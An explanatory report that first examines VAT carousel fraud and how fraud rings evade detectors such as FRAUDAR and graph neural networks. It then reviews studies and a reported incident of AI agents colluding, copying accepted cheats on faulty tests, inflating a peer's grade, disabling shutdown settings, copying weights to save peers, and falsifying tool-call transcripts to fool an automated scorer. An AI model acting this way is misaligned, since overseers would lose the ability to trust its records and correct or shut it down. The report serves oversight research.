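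The detectors explain only part of the gap between 0.97% and 24.2%, because the two studies cover different periods and Dubach's figure is a median across markets. Sirolly and colleagues provide a fairer comparison on their own data. Pairs of accounts that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes produced 7.5% of all trading, less than a third of the share the scoring method flagged.

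*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses another simple screen to clean its Polymarket data, excluding purchases by any account whose trading is concentrated among very few counterparties (a Herfindahl index of at least 0.5). An account that divides its trading equally between two partners has an index of exactly 0.5. The screen would also exclude an honest newcomer who had bought once from a single seller (an index of 1), but it would miss an account that spread its trades equally among 200 accomplices (an index of 0.005).

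## How fraud rings adapt, and what detectors can still guarantee

Fraud rings change how they trade when tax authorities change the rules, so a detector that caught earlier rings may miss new ones. This can be traced over several years in British carousel fraud, because HMRC published yearly estimates and Parliament examined its methods.

### British countermeasures, 2003 to 2007

A 2003 law made firms liable for VAT left unpaid elsewhere in their supply chain, but at first it covered only telephones, computers and their parts. *Stopping the Carousel*, a 2007 report to the House of Lords by the Select Committee on European Union, shows HMRC's estimates of the fraud falling from £1.5–2.3 billion in 2002/03 to £1.1–1.7 billion in 2003/04. The ranges overlap, so the true fall may have been small.

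HMRC was also refusing refunds on the grounds that carousel sales were not real economic activity. An adviser to the European Court of Justice questioned this argument in early 2005, when suspicious trading began to rise again. The court rejected it in January 2006, and HMRC blamed the ruling for a further surge. HMRC's estimate of the fraud for 2005/06 was £3.5–4.75 billion, but it had changed its method that year, and the old method gave £1.4–2.4 billion. HMRC preferred the higher figure because it fitted what investigators were seeing.

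After July 2006, HMRC had to check whole chains to apply the Kittel test, and some chains had more than 600 companies, according to *Tackling MTIC Fraud*, a chapter of a report by the Select Committee on European Union. The campaign against MTIC fraud occupied over 1,500 staff and cost £95 million a year. Some groups responded by exporting to countries outside the EU, which the EU's arrangements for exchanging VAT information did not cover. HMRC then used customs agreements to trace the goods.

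### The reverse charge

In June 2007 the UK introduced a reverse charge on phones and computer chips. When one VAT-registered firm sells to another under this rule, the seller charges no VAT and the buyer both declares and deducts it, as in a sale between member states. The treasury collects the whole tax on the final sale to a consumer. In the earlier phone example, the missing trader would receive 100 instead of 120 and have no VAT to steal. The broker would buy the phones for 101, export them for 102 and have no refund to claim.

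HMRC's estimate of attempted fraud fell from £3.5–4.5 billion in 2006/07 to £1.0–2.5 billion in 2007/08. The fall began before the reverse charge took effect, while HMRC was withholding refunds, so the reverse charge cannot explain all of it. But British phone exports to Dubai, a common destination in carousel fraud, dropped rapidly after the charge came in.

The rule also concentrates the risk in the last firm. The shop in the earlier timber example owed 10 in VAT. Under a reverse charge it would owe the full 40 it collected, so the treasury would lose four times as much if the shop disappeared. Andrew and Baer point out that auditors also lose the trail of tax payments they normally follow from firm to firm.

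### The move to carbon permits

The Lords committee expected the fraud to "mutate into other sectors", and within two years it had spread to carbon permits. Each permit allows its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, and firms trade permits electronically across the EU. Missing traders could use permits as they had used phones, but no goods crossed a border, so officers had nothing to stamp or scan.

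Carbon trading platforms had an unprecedented rise in volume in late 2008, and trading peaked in May 2009. Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) put the loss at about €5 billion over 18 months and estimated that fraud accounted for up to 90% of market volume in some countries. After France, the Netherlands, the UK and Spain changed their tax rules, volume there fell by up to 90%. Honest firms that could deduct the VAT had little reason to stop trading when it was removed, so the fall supports Europol's estimate that most of the trade was fraudulent.

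National registries recorded every permit transfer and passed the details to a central EU log. Those records showed who held each permit, but not whether the seller had paid its VAT. A genuine transfer could therefore still be part of the fraud.

An authority that monitored only phones and chips would have seen fraud fall after 2007 and missed the fraud in permits. Other narrow checks also failed. Contra-trading defeated the check for large refund claims, and customs officers' logs of phone serial numbers were useless for products without serial numbers. Unexplained volume is a more general warning sign, since it appeared in both phones and permits, but governments took months to act on it.

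Blocking one product still helped. HMRC's estimate of attempted fraud continued to fall, to £1.0–1.5 billion in 2009/10, so the fraudsters did not replace everything they had lost. They did not abandon electronics either. EPPO's *Investigation Goliath* (2025) announced charges against five people over an alleged €188 million VAT fraud in electronic goods between 2019 and 2023.

### Changes to the shape of a ring

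Rings can also rearrange their transactions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, built test data for money-laundering detectors by simulating launderers who add intermediaries, split or merge accounts, and adjust amounts and dates. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes fraudsters who spread their links more thinly or add links to ordinary parties. Different changes weaken different detectors:

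| Change | Detector it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | Searches for short cycles | The ring is longer than the search allows |
| Less volume per link | Value thresholds and density scores | No link or group stands out |
| Ordinary-looking partners | Scores that average over partners | Honest partners dilute the suspicion |

The third change would affect the Polymarket wash-trading score, which averages each account's own score with those of its partners. It could also make the groups in the Bulgarian method harder to tell apart, because that method relies on how much firms trade with one another. But these changes also burden the ring, because each extra buffer takes a share of the profit and each extra account takes effort to create and run.

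### FRAUDAR: a score that camouflage cannot lower

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector for rings that use camouflage. It works on a graph with users on one side and objects on the other, such as reviewers and the products they review. A fraud ring consists of fake accounts and the products whose owners pay them. For any set S of users and objects, the density score is

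g(S) = f(S) ÷ |S|

where f(S) is the total weight of the links inside the set and |S| is the number of users and objects in it. Investigators can also add weight for members they already suspect. A link to an object that has d links in total weighs

1 ÷ log(d + 5)

Suppose 20 fake accounts each review the same 10 products, which nobody else reviews. Each product has 20 reviews, so with natural logarithms each link weighs 1/log(25), or 0.31. The 200 links weigh about 62 in total, and dividing by the 30 members (20 accounts and 10 products) gives a score of 2.07.

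A review of a product with 5,000 reviews gets a weight of only 0.12. Popular products attract many honest reviewers, so reviewing one is weak evidence of fraud. Without this lower weight, popular products and their reviewers could form a denser set than the fraud ring.

Now suppose each fake account also reviews 40 popular products as camouflage. Only a fifth of its reviews now go to the ring's products, so a detector that averages over all of an account's activity would rate it much less suspicious. The ring's score remains 2.07, though, because the new reviews change neither the 200 links inside the ring nor the number of reviews its products have. This works because each link's weight depends only on how many reviews the product has. If it depended on how many reviews the user had written, fake accounts could lower their score by writing more.

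Checking every possible set would take far too long, so FRAUDAR uses a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead:

1. Start with all the users and objects.
2. Remove the one whose links to the remaining members have the least total weight.
3. Repeat until nothing is left, and return the highest-scoring set found along the way.

Hooi and colleagues prove that the returned set scores at least half the best possible score, g*. Within the best set, each member's links must weigh at least g* in total, or removing that member would raise the score. Just before the search first removes a member of the best set, the whole best set is still present, so that member's links weigh at least g*. The search always removes the member with the least weight, so every other remaining member's links also weigh at least g*. Adding up these weights counts each link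 twice, once from each end, so the set at that moment scores at least g*/2.

### Limits of the FRAUDAR guarantee

The guarantee applies to the score of the returned set, not to who is in it. If an honest community scores at least half as much as the ring, the search can return the community and still satisfy the theorem. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that FRAUDAR is unlikely to detect a ring much less dense than the densest honest community.

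A ring can lower its density by using more accounts. If 100 accounts had written the 200 reviews in the example, the score would have been 0.56 instead of 2.07. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* identifies this as a weakness of FRAUDAR. But the detector would at least have made the ring use five times as many accounts for the same number of reviews.

Links from honest users can also lower the score. If each of the ring's products attracted 20 honest reviews, the ring's links would weigh less and its score would fall to 1.75. Hooi and colleagues therefore assume that fake links make up at least a certain fraction of each paying customer's total. With that fraction at one half, they calculated how dense a ring in a set of TripAdvisor reviews could be without being detected. A ring of 50 accounts and 100 to 1,000 products would have to keep its density below 2%,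 or less than one fake review per product on average.

FRAUDAR also flagged 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed in a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows. Of all possible links between the two groups, 68% were present. Reviewers who did not know which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged judged 57% of a sample of the followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. The flagged set contained a lot of fraud, but an exchange or tax authority could not punish everyone in such a set without further evidence.

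A carousel may not be dense. If each firm sells to only one other, the ring has no more links than firms, so a density score is unlikely to reveal it.

### Attacks on detectors that learn

Many newer detectors are graph neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. They represent each party as a list of numbers and repeatedly update that list using the lists of the parties linked to it. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) described how fraudsters could weaken such a detector by linking to many honest parties, and proposed CARE-GNN as a more resistant design.

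Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested CARE-GNN and two similar detectors against simulated gangs that added new accounts and links. The program that planned the attacks practised on a simpler network and had no access to the detectors. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraud that each detector missed:

| Detector | Fake news, before attack | After | Insurance fraud, before attack | After |
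|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% | 88% | 16% | 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% | 89% | 16% | 20% |
| GAGA | 22% | 41% | 16% | 27% |

The damage depended heavily on the data and on the size of the gang. After the attack, CARE-GNN missed 99% of the fraud by gangs with the most connections in the fake news data, compared with 59% for those with the fewest.

Chen and colleagues found that standard test data can make detectors look more robust than they are. Many datasets contain fraud built from a few fixed templates, which a detector can learn to recognise. The researchers altered the fraud in one such dataset with a program that learned which changes made detection harder. They measured average precision, which is the share of fraud among the transactions ranked at or above each fraudulent one, averaged over all the fraudulent ones. One graph network's score fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Its score fell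 further, to 0.43, when the program learned from a different type of detector, so keeping a detector's design secret may not protect it.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tested a worst case in which the attacker knows everything about the detector and can redirect anyone's transactions. On artificial graphs of about 49,000 transactions, redirecting 10% of them cut the detector's score on a measure similar to average precision from 99% to 80%. For cycles of five or six parties, the score fell below 60%. The attack could do nearly as much damage while hardly changing the number of two- and three-party cycles, so an overseer who counted only short cycles might not notice it. Some of the drop may have occurred because redirecting the transactions actually broke some cycles.

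In a more realistic test on simulated bank data, criminals could redirect only their own illegal transfers, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. The detector's score fell by less than 5% when they redirected 5% or fewer of these transfers, and by up to a fifth when they redirected as many as half.

### How much defences restore

Heijmans and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which the detector learns from examples that an attack program has altered. On the artificial graphs, this raised the score under attack from 80% to about 88%, with almost no loss on unaltered data. On the bank data, the attack still lowered the score about as much as random redirection had before adversarial training. These tests used the same kind of attack as the training, so a ring using a different method might do more damage.

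Information about the account holders helps a little. When Chen and colleagues added profiles of the people and businesses behind the transactions to the inputs of four graph networks, average precision rose by 0.01 to 0.05. *BlazingAML* (2026) counts known patterns, such as cycles, and passes the counts to a classifier, because launderers change their methods too often for pattern matching alone to work.

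Some detectors need no labelled examples of fraud. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) learns from parties assumed to be honest. It caught 80.5% of fraudsters who camouflaged their links in one dataset and 65.5% in another, with false positive rates of 4% to 5%. When fraudsters made up a tenth of the supposedly honest parties, the detection rate fell to 39% in the first dataset but hardly changed in the second. Defences against one form of camouflage may also fail in other settings. *CAMERA* (2026) found that detectors that remove suspicious links did well on data from Reddit but poorly on other datasets, including Instagram.

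A stronger defence is a mathematical certificate that no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's answer. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), such certificates cover only restricted attacks and modest numbers of changes. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) showed that altering a single attribute could make existing detectors give wrong predictions in up to 75.8% of cases on Amazon and Yelp data.

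### What a ring cannot cheaply change

A ring can fake invoices more easily than it can obtain the goods they list. If it claims to ship phones it doesn't have, it must fill the boxes with something else, such as stones, or rely on nobody opening them. Inspection would not have exposed the carbon fraud, however, because the permits were real.

The money also has to return to where it started to fund another round, so investigators who can obtain bank records may find a ring they couldn't detect from the invoices. Acquisition fraud, in which the goods end up in real shops, doesn't need this circular flow of money, and many British fraudsters switched to it after HMRC stopped their carousels.

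Both frauds leave tax unpaid because that tax is what the fraudsters steal. In the phone example, the treasury lost 20. If the ring added ten more buffers, each would pay a little VAT on its profit, but the broker's refund would grow by the same total, so the treasury would still lose 20. Officials would see the gap in the treasury's own receipts if they added up the tax from the whole chain before paying the refund.

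## Controlled experiments: whether AI agents collude and cover for one another

Researchers have tested whether AI agents will collude, and the results depend heavily on what the agents were told. Some researchers ordered the agents to collude. Others gave them a reason to cheat, such as a reward or a threat to a colleague, and a few gave them only an opportunity. When an agent colludes on orders, it shows that it is able to, but not whether it would in ordinary work.

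### Agents with orders to collude

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated a social network of 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all AI agents. The researchers told the fraudsters that they belonged to a malicious group and should earn as much money as possible. The fraudsters could message one another privately, recognise one another's posts, and comment on them while posing as ordinary users.

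Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 took money from 41% of the users, those on Claude 4.0 Sonnet from 17%, and those on GPT-4o from 4%. Llama 3.1 405B often refused to act, but no other model refused more than 0.3% of the time. The ordinary users all ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, so the figures partly measure how easily that model is deceived.

These fraudsters supported one another's false statements by posing as strangers and vouching for each other's posts in comments. But they were writing for victims, who have less reason than an overseer to check.

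*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) is closer to the payment example. In its experiment, agents on a review board vote on code changes that hide a flaw, such as a missing access check. Colluders receive a private motive for approving the change and a cover story that sounds like a reasonable engineering trade-off. They won approval in 316 of 504 attempts (63%). In a pilot, groups without colluders never reached a majority for approval.

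In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had several GPT-4.1 mini agents tell a team scheduling meetings the same lie about a colleague, for instance that the colleague would be away all week. In most network layouts, the team's belief in the lie rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. An overseer who allowed for collusion would have given each repetition less weight than the one before.

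*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* simulated a vehicle market in which every buyer received a prompt that encouraged collusion. Buyers running in the coding tools Codex and Cursor each scored 9 for collusion, while buyers on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet refused to collude and scored 1.

### Agents with a reason to collude

In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, Za, Panos and colleagues (2025) gave agents an incentive to get code with a backdoor (a hidden security hole) through peer review, but very little help in coordinating. Over ten rounds, six of the seven models submitted impaired code in 35% to 76% of attempts, while GPT-5 did so in at most 10%.

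Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families also sent 29% to 39% of their review requests to fellow saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Za and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of selective coordination. Most requests still went to other reviewers, and a request to a fellow saboteur produces a false record only if that reviewer approves code it knows to be bad.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. The listed prices were accurate, so the agents colluded without creating a false record.

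Anthropic also found false records without collusion. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. The agents soon began to sabotage each other's work. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, planned to have its Rust program report "typescript" in its health check so that a rival's monitoring script would mistake it for the rival's own program. Other agents disguised malicious code as a competitor's work.

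The buyer and seller's opposed interests kept the invoice accurate in the timber example, but here opposed interests led to false records because each agent could write to records that its rivals relied on. Newer models handled the conflict better, and 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

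Vaid then put agents into teams of four or sixteen with a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents had produced these cheats themselves, so perhaps they appeared on problems where cheating was easier. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record:

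| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

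The agents seem to have taken the label as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even before anyone had cheated, the sentence explaining the label, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated, which Vaid describes as spontaneous. But those agents had read the sentence, so the set-up partly invited them to cheat.

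Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% if the record marked it as accepted. But agents may not give such warnings unprompted. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, hardly any agents posted anything after a teammate announced that it had cheated.

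When a cheat is accepted, the record correctly shows that the code passed the visible tests, but readers will wrongly conclude that the code works. Several agents can therefore leave matching, misleading records without agreeing to. In Vaid's first experiment, every cheater wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would not have connected them. A graph of which agents were neighbours might have, since in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

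None of this required one agent to vouch for another. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed its own method made no difference. The experiments also cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and 16,129 of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

### False reports that protect a colleague

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether an agent would misreport another agent's performance to save it from shutdown. The group's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the full set-up. In one task, an agent writes a report on the finances of a second agent, whose accounts show steady losses. Company guidelines require a grade of C for such losses, and a C leads to the second agent's shutdown. The prompt requests only a report and doesn't mention protecting anyone. The first agent also has a memory file that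 records how well the two have cooperated in past games.

The researchers measure how often the agent inflates the grade, then subtract the rate in a version with no shutdown rule to remove the effect of ordinary leniency and mistakes. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected both themselves and their peers in some way. Models put errors into reports, disabled the shutdown setting, or copied a peer's weights (the file that contains the model) to another server.

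*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. In most tasks, agents again protected a peer more often if the two had cooperated well. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

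The replication then replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. This made no significant difference across four models. The agents seem lenient towards colleagues in general, rather than loyal to other AI systems.

Some models object openly instead. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* sorted the behaviour of four models into strategically overriding the shutdown, refusing on moral grounds, and complying fully. An agent that refuses to grade another agent obstructs the overseer but does not create a false record.

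An agent that inflates another agent's grade creates a false record in that agent's favor, but this is not collusion because the graded agent has no part in it. The accounts still show the losses, so an overseer who opened them would see that the grade was wrong.

### Agents with only an opportunity

Nakamura and colleagues also tested agents without giving them any reason to collude. Teams divided up software jobs, hospital patients or meeting times, and the researchers could calculate how far each agent's result fell short of the best it could have achieved. They gave two members of each team a private channel and measured whether the pair gained relative to its teammates, compared with runs in which everyone used one public channel. A language model also rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. A second set of pairs was told to maximise their joint reward.

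| Result | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Pair gained relative to teammates | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have some tendency to collude unprompted. The finding that 11 of 19 models gained from a private channel is weak evidence for this, because any gain above zero counts. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, at least 11 would gain about a third of the time. Private channels also give a pair more room to communicate, and the researchers cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In their printed example of an unprompted message, one agent claims a task and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work, which an overseer would normally welcome.

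The study also found what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper", in which agents use their messages to plan collusion but often don't carry out the plan. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the collusion rating and the pair's gain was −0.24 without instructions and −0.14 with them, neither clearly different from zero. An overseer who read only the messages would therefore suspect some harmless pairs and miss some harmful ones.

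Some agents may have lacked the means to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, groups told to collude usually succeeded if they included the agent in charge of supplies, but groups made up only of department agents often failed.

Agents also make false statements without any sign of a plan. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between agents that traded with one another over long periods. Most of the false claims concerned past events, with 137 about payments and 70 about transfers of goods. The agents could have checked any payment in the bank ledger. No tool could verify the claims about transfers, and the study could not establish whether the agents had lost track of what they had done or were misrepresenting it.

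Agents may repeat an unverified claim as though somebody had checked it. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), one agent passed another a claim that somebody had authorised an action. The claim survived the handover, but the warning that it was unverified weakened or disappeared, and later agents became much more likely to approve risky actions. The problem persisted when agents summarised messages or compressed their memories. Rewording the handover helped some models more than others, and could make agents refuse too much. The paper recommends storing a claim's verification status in a separate field and checking that it survives every handover.

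In the payment example, the coding agent might write "tests should pass, not yet run", and the summarising agent might shorten this to "tests pass". The summary would be false even though neither agent had tried to deceive anyone.

Groups can also agree on a wrong answer even when every member is honest. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An overseer who saw only the votes could mistake a group that honestly chose the wrong option for colluders.

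### Whether staged experiments predict real conduct

Critics can object that researchers wrote the agents' memories, chose their rewards and left the loopholes open. An agent might treat the situation as a game or recognise it as a test, and behave differently in real use. This is a serious objection to any estimate of how often agents would collude, and a decisive one if the agents had orders to defraud people, because obeying those orders doesn't show what they would do without them.

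Artificial settings are less of a problem for comparisons within an experiment. Vaid's agents worked on the same kind of artificial problem whether or not the record contained an accepted cheat, so the setting alone cannot explain the jump from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1, though it could still affect the size of the jump.

Potter's group answered the objection by moving two tasks into Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that programmers use for real work. The agents again copied a peer's weights to save them. In 16 runs the agents noticed that the weight file was almost entirely zeros, and in two of these they found the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour in these runs, though 16 are too few to rule one out. Both tasks involved moving files, so the results do not show that agents would inflate grades in the same tools.

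Staged tests can also make agents look more honest than they are. The essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports that some cover-up scenarios did not elicit misconduct because they were "too legible", meaning the test's purpose was too obvious. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic for this reason, but did not measure whether the agents recognised them as tests.

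The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists three real incidents, including the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Such cases show that agents can coordinate when no researcher is trying to elicit it. They do not show how often this happens, and in one of the three a human hacking group had divided the work among the agents.

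### How close the experiments come to a full false set

In a full set of fabricated records, like the one in the payment example, several agents with different roles would each write a false record that supports the others. The closest experimental design is a scenario in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), which also involves payment software. One agent is told to write code with a hidden flaw, and a second is told to write tests that look thorough but never run the flawed part. An honest reviewer and an honest deployer then receive the code and tests.

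The check that exposed the false report in the payment example would not work in this scenario. The tests really do run and pass, so the execution log matches the test report, just as the scrap metal matched the weight on the customs papers. The overseer would need a test that neither colluder had written.

| Experiment | What led the agents to do it | Misleading record | Support from another agent |
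|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Orders | Fraudulent posts | Comments from accomplices |
| *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* | Orders | Approvals of flawed code | Votes from other colluders |
| *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* | Orders | Tests that avoid the flaw | Code and tests that fit together |
| Za and colleagues | Incentive | Impaired code presented for approval | Requests to fellow saboteurs |
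| Vaid | An accepted cheat in view | Passes on a faulty test | None needed |
| Potter and colleagues | Threat to a colleague | Inflated grades | None from the colleague |

In all the experiments where agents supported one another's false records, they were acting on orders. Agents without orders produced only parts of a set of corroborating records. The nine pairs of agents in Cahyono that openly agreed to waive a checking rule fall in between.

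A closer test would give agents the ordinary roles of coder, tester, reviewer and summariser, reward them for finishing, and never mention deception. The researchers would keep an execution log and hidden tests out of the agents' reach, and count how often all four reports agreed with one another but conflicted with those records. They would also need a comparison group whose reviewer gained nothing from the team's success. Until somebody runs such a test on realistic work, overseers have no measured probability of collusion for the Bayes calculation.

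## Observed agents: altered transcripts and ratings without transactions

Evidence from running systems avoids one weakness of staged experiments, because nobody arranged the agents' situation to study collusion. During the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some agents altered the logs of their own actions. In public registries where almost anyone can rate an AI agent, reviewers have left more than 150,000 ratings, and hardly any cite a transaction.

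### Falsified tool calls in July 2026

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

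*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results.

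The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check each transcript to see whether the agent had used the specified weakness, so they wanted transcripts of break-ins that had not happened. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

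Some agents made their logs show actions they had not taken. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. A tool call is a command that an agent sends to a tool and the result it gets back. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. This figure and the one for falsified calls are probably too low. The search for falsified calls missed some known cases, and earlier estimates put interest at around 50%, using looser criteria that also counted other ways of tampering with the scorer. However, the percentages cover only agents that used the message board, not all of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

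At least a dozen agents developed tampering methods and posted them on the board, and nearly a hundred others repeated the results. This fits the definition of collusion, because the agents coordinated to falsify records that their overseer might use. But the investigators report no group of transcripts that supported one another's false claims, as the records in the payment example did. Every falsified call they found was a small, obvious test of a method, and they found no transcript in which an agent had staged a whole break-in. Many agents also wanted to delete earlier entries, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, when the study period ended.

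In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about falsifying transcripts was always about fooling the automated scorer, never a person. One agent wrote, "Our fake could be detailed enough". The agents did not disguise this reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Some of them wrote that they would test a false result and then did so, which no agent in AI Digest's study did.

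A few false descriptions could have misled people. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under the label "isolated diagnostics". Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to evade human detection. They found no agent that told a human about the cheating or the attack, and only three to six that considered telling one.

The agents also had trouble trusting one another's records. On 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. As with PeerReview's signed logs, the signatures could not show whether a message was true. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

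### Tracing messages back to transcripts

A transcript can also mislead by leaving something out. To find out how much was missing, the investigators compared the transcripts with a copy of the message board. For each message an agent posted, its transcript should contain the posting action.

They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had AI analysts search the transcripts for the source of each. The analysts traced 93 messages to the exact action that sent them. They traced six more only to the agent, usually because its transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's computing environment reset. They could not find the author of the remaining message.

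Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. If the analysts could trace 93 of the 100 sampled messages to an action, the share for the whole board could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

The same check had exposed a much larger gap on an earlier visit, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. It then ran a simple search for the board's address and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators discovered that agents had successfully falsified tool calls only on this last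 visit, when they had the larger collection.

Like mirror statistics on trade, message tracing compares two records of the same event. It tests whether transcripts are complete, not whether they are accurate. Even if an analyst finds the action that posted a message, every other action in that transcript could be false. Tracing also cannot reveal a missing action that left no message on the board.

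The board is also not an independent record, because the agents under review wrote it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. However, OpenAI says that by 19 July, the day before it copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

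### Why subtle falsification remains possible

The investigators could recognise a falsified tool call only if something in the transcript looked wrong, so a more skilful agent could have escaped detection by recording a plausible command with a plausible result. Wijk and colleagues doubt that this happened, because they would have expected to find some attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. They also noticed no message on the board announcing such a success, although they did not search thoroughly.

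This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a search known to be incomplete, which missed, for example, falsified calls by the agent that had founded the board. Comparison with a record the agents could not alter, like the execution log in the payment example, would be a stronger test. The methods the agents had developed by then also required preparations that appeared in the transcript, so a reader could look for those as well as odd results.

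Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators could not read everything and relied on AI analysts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model.

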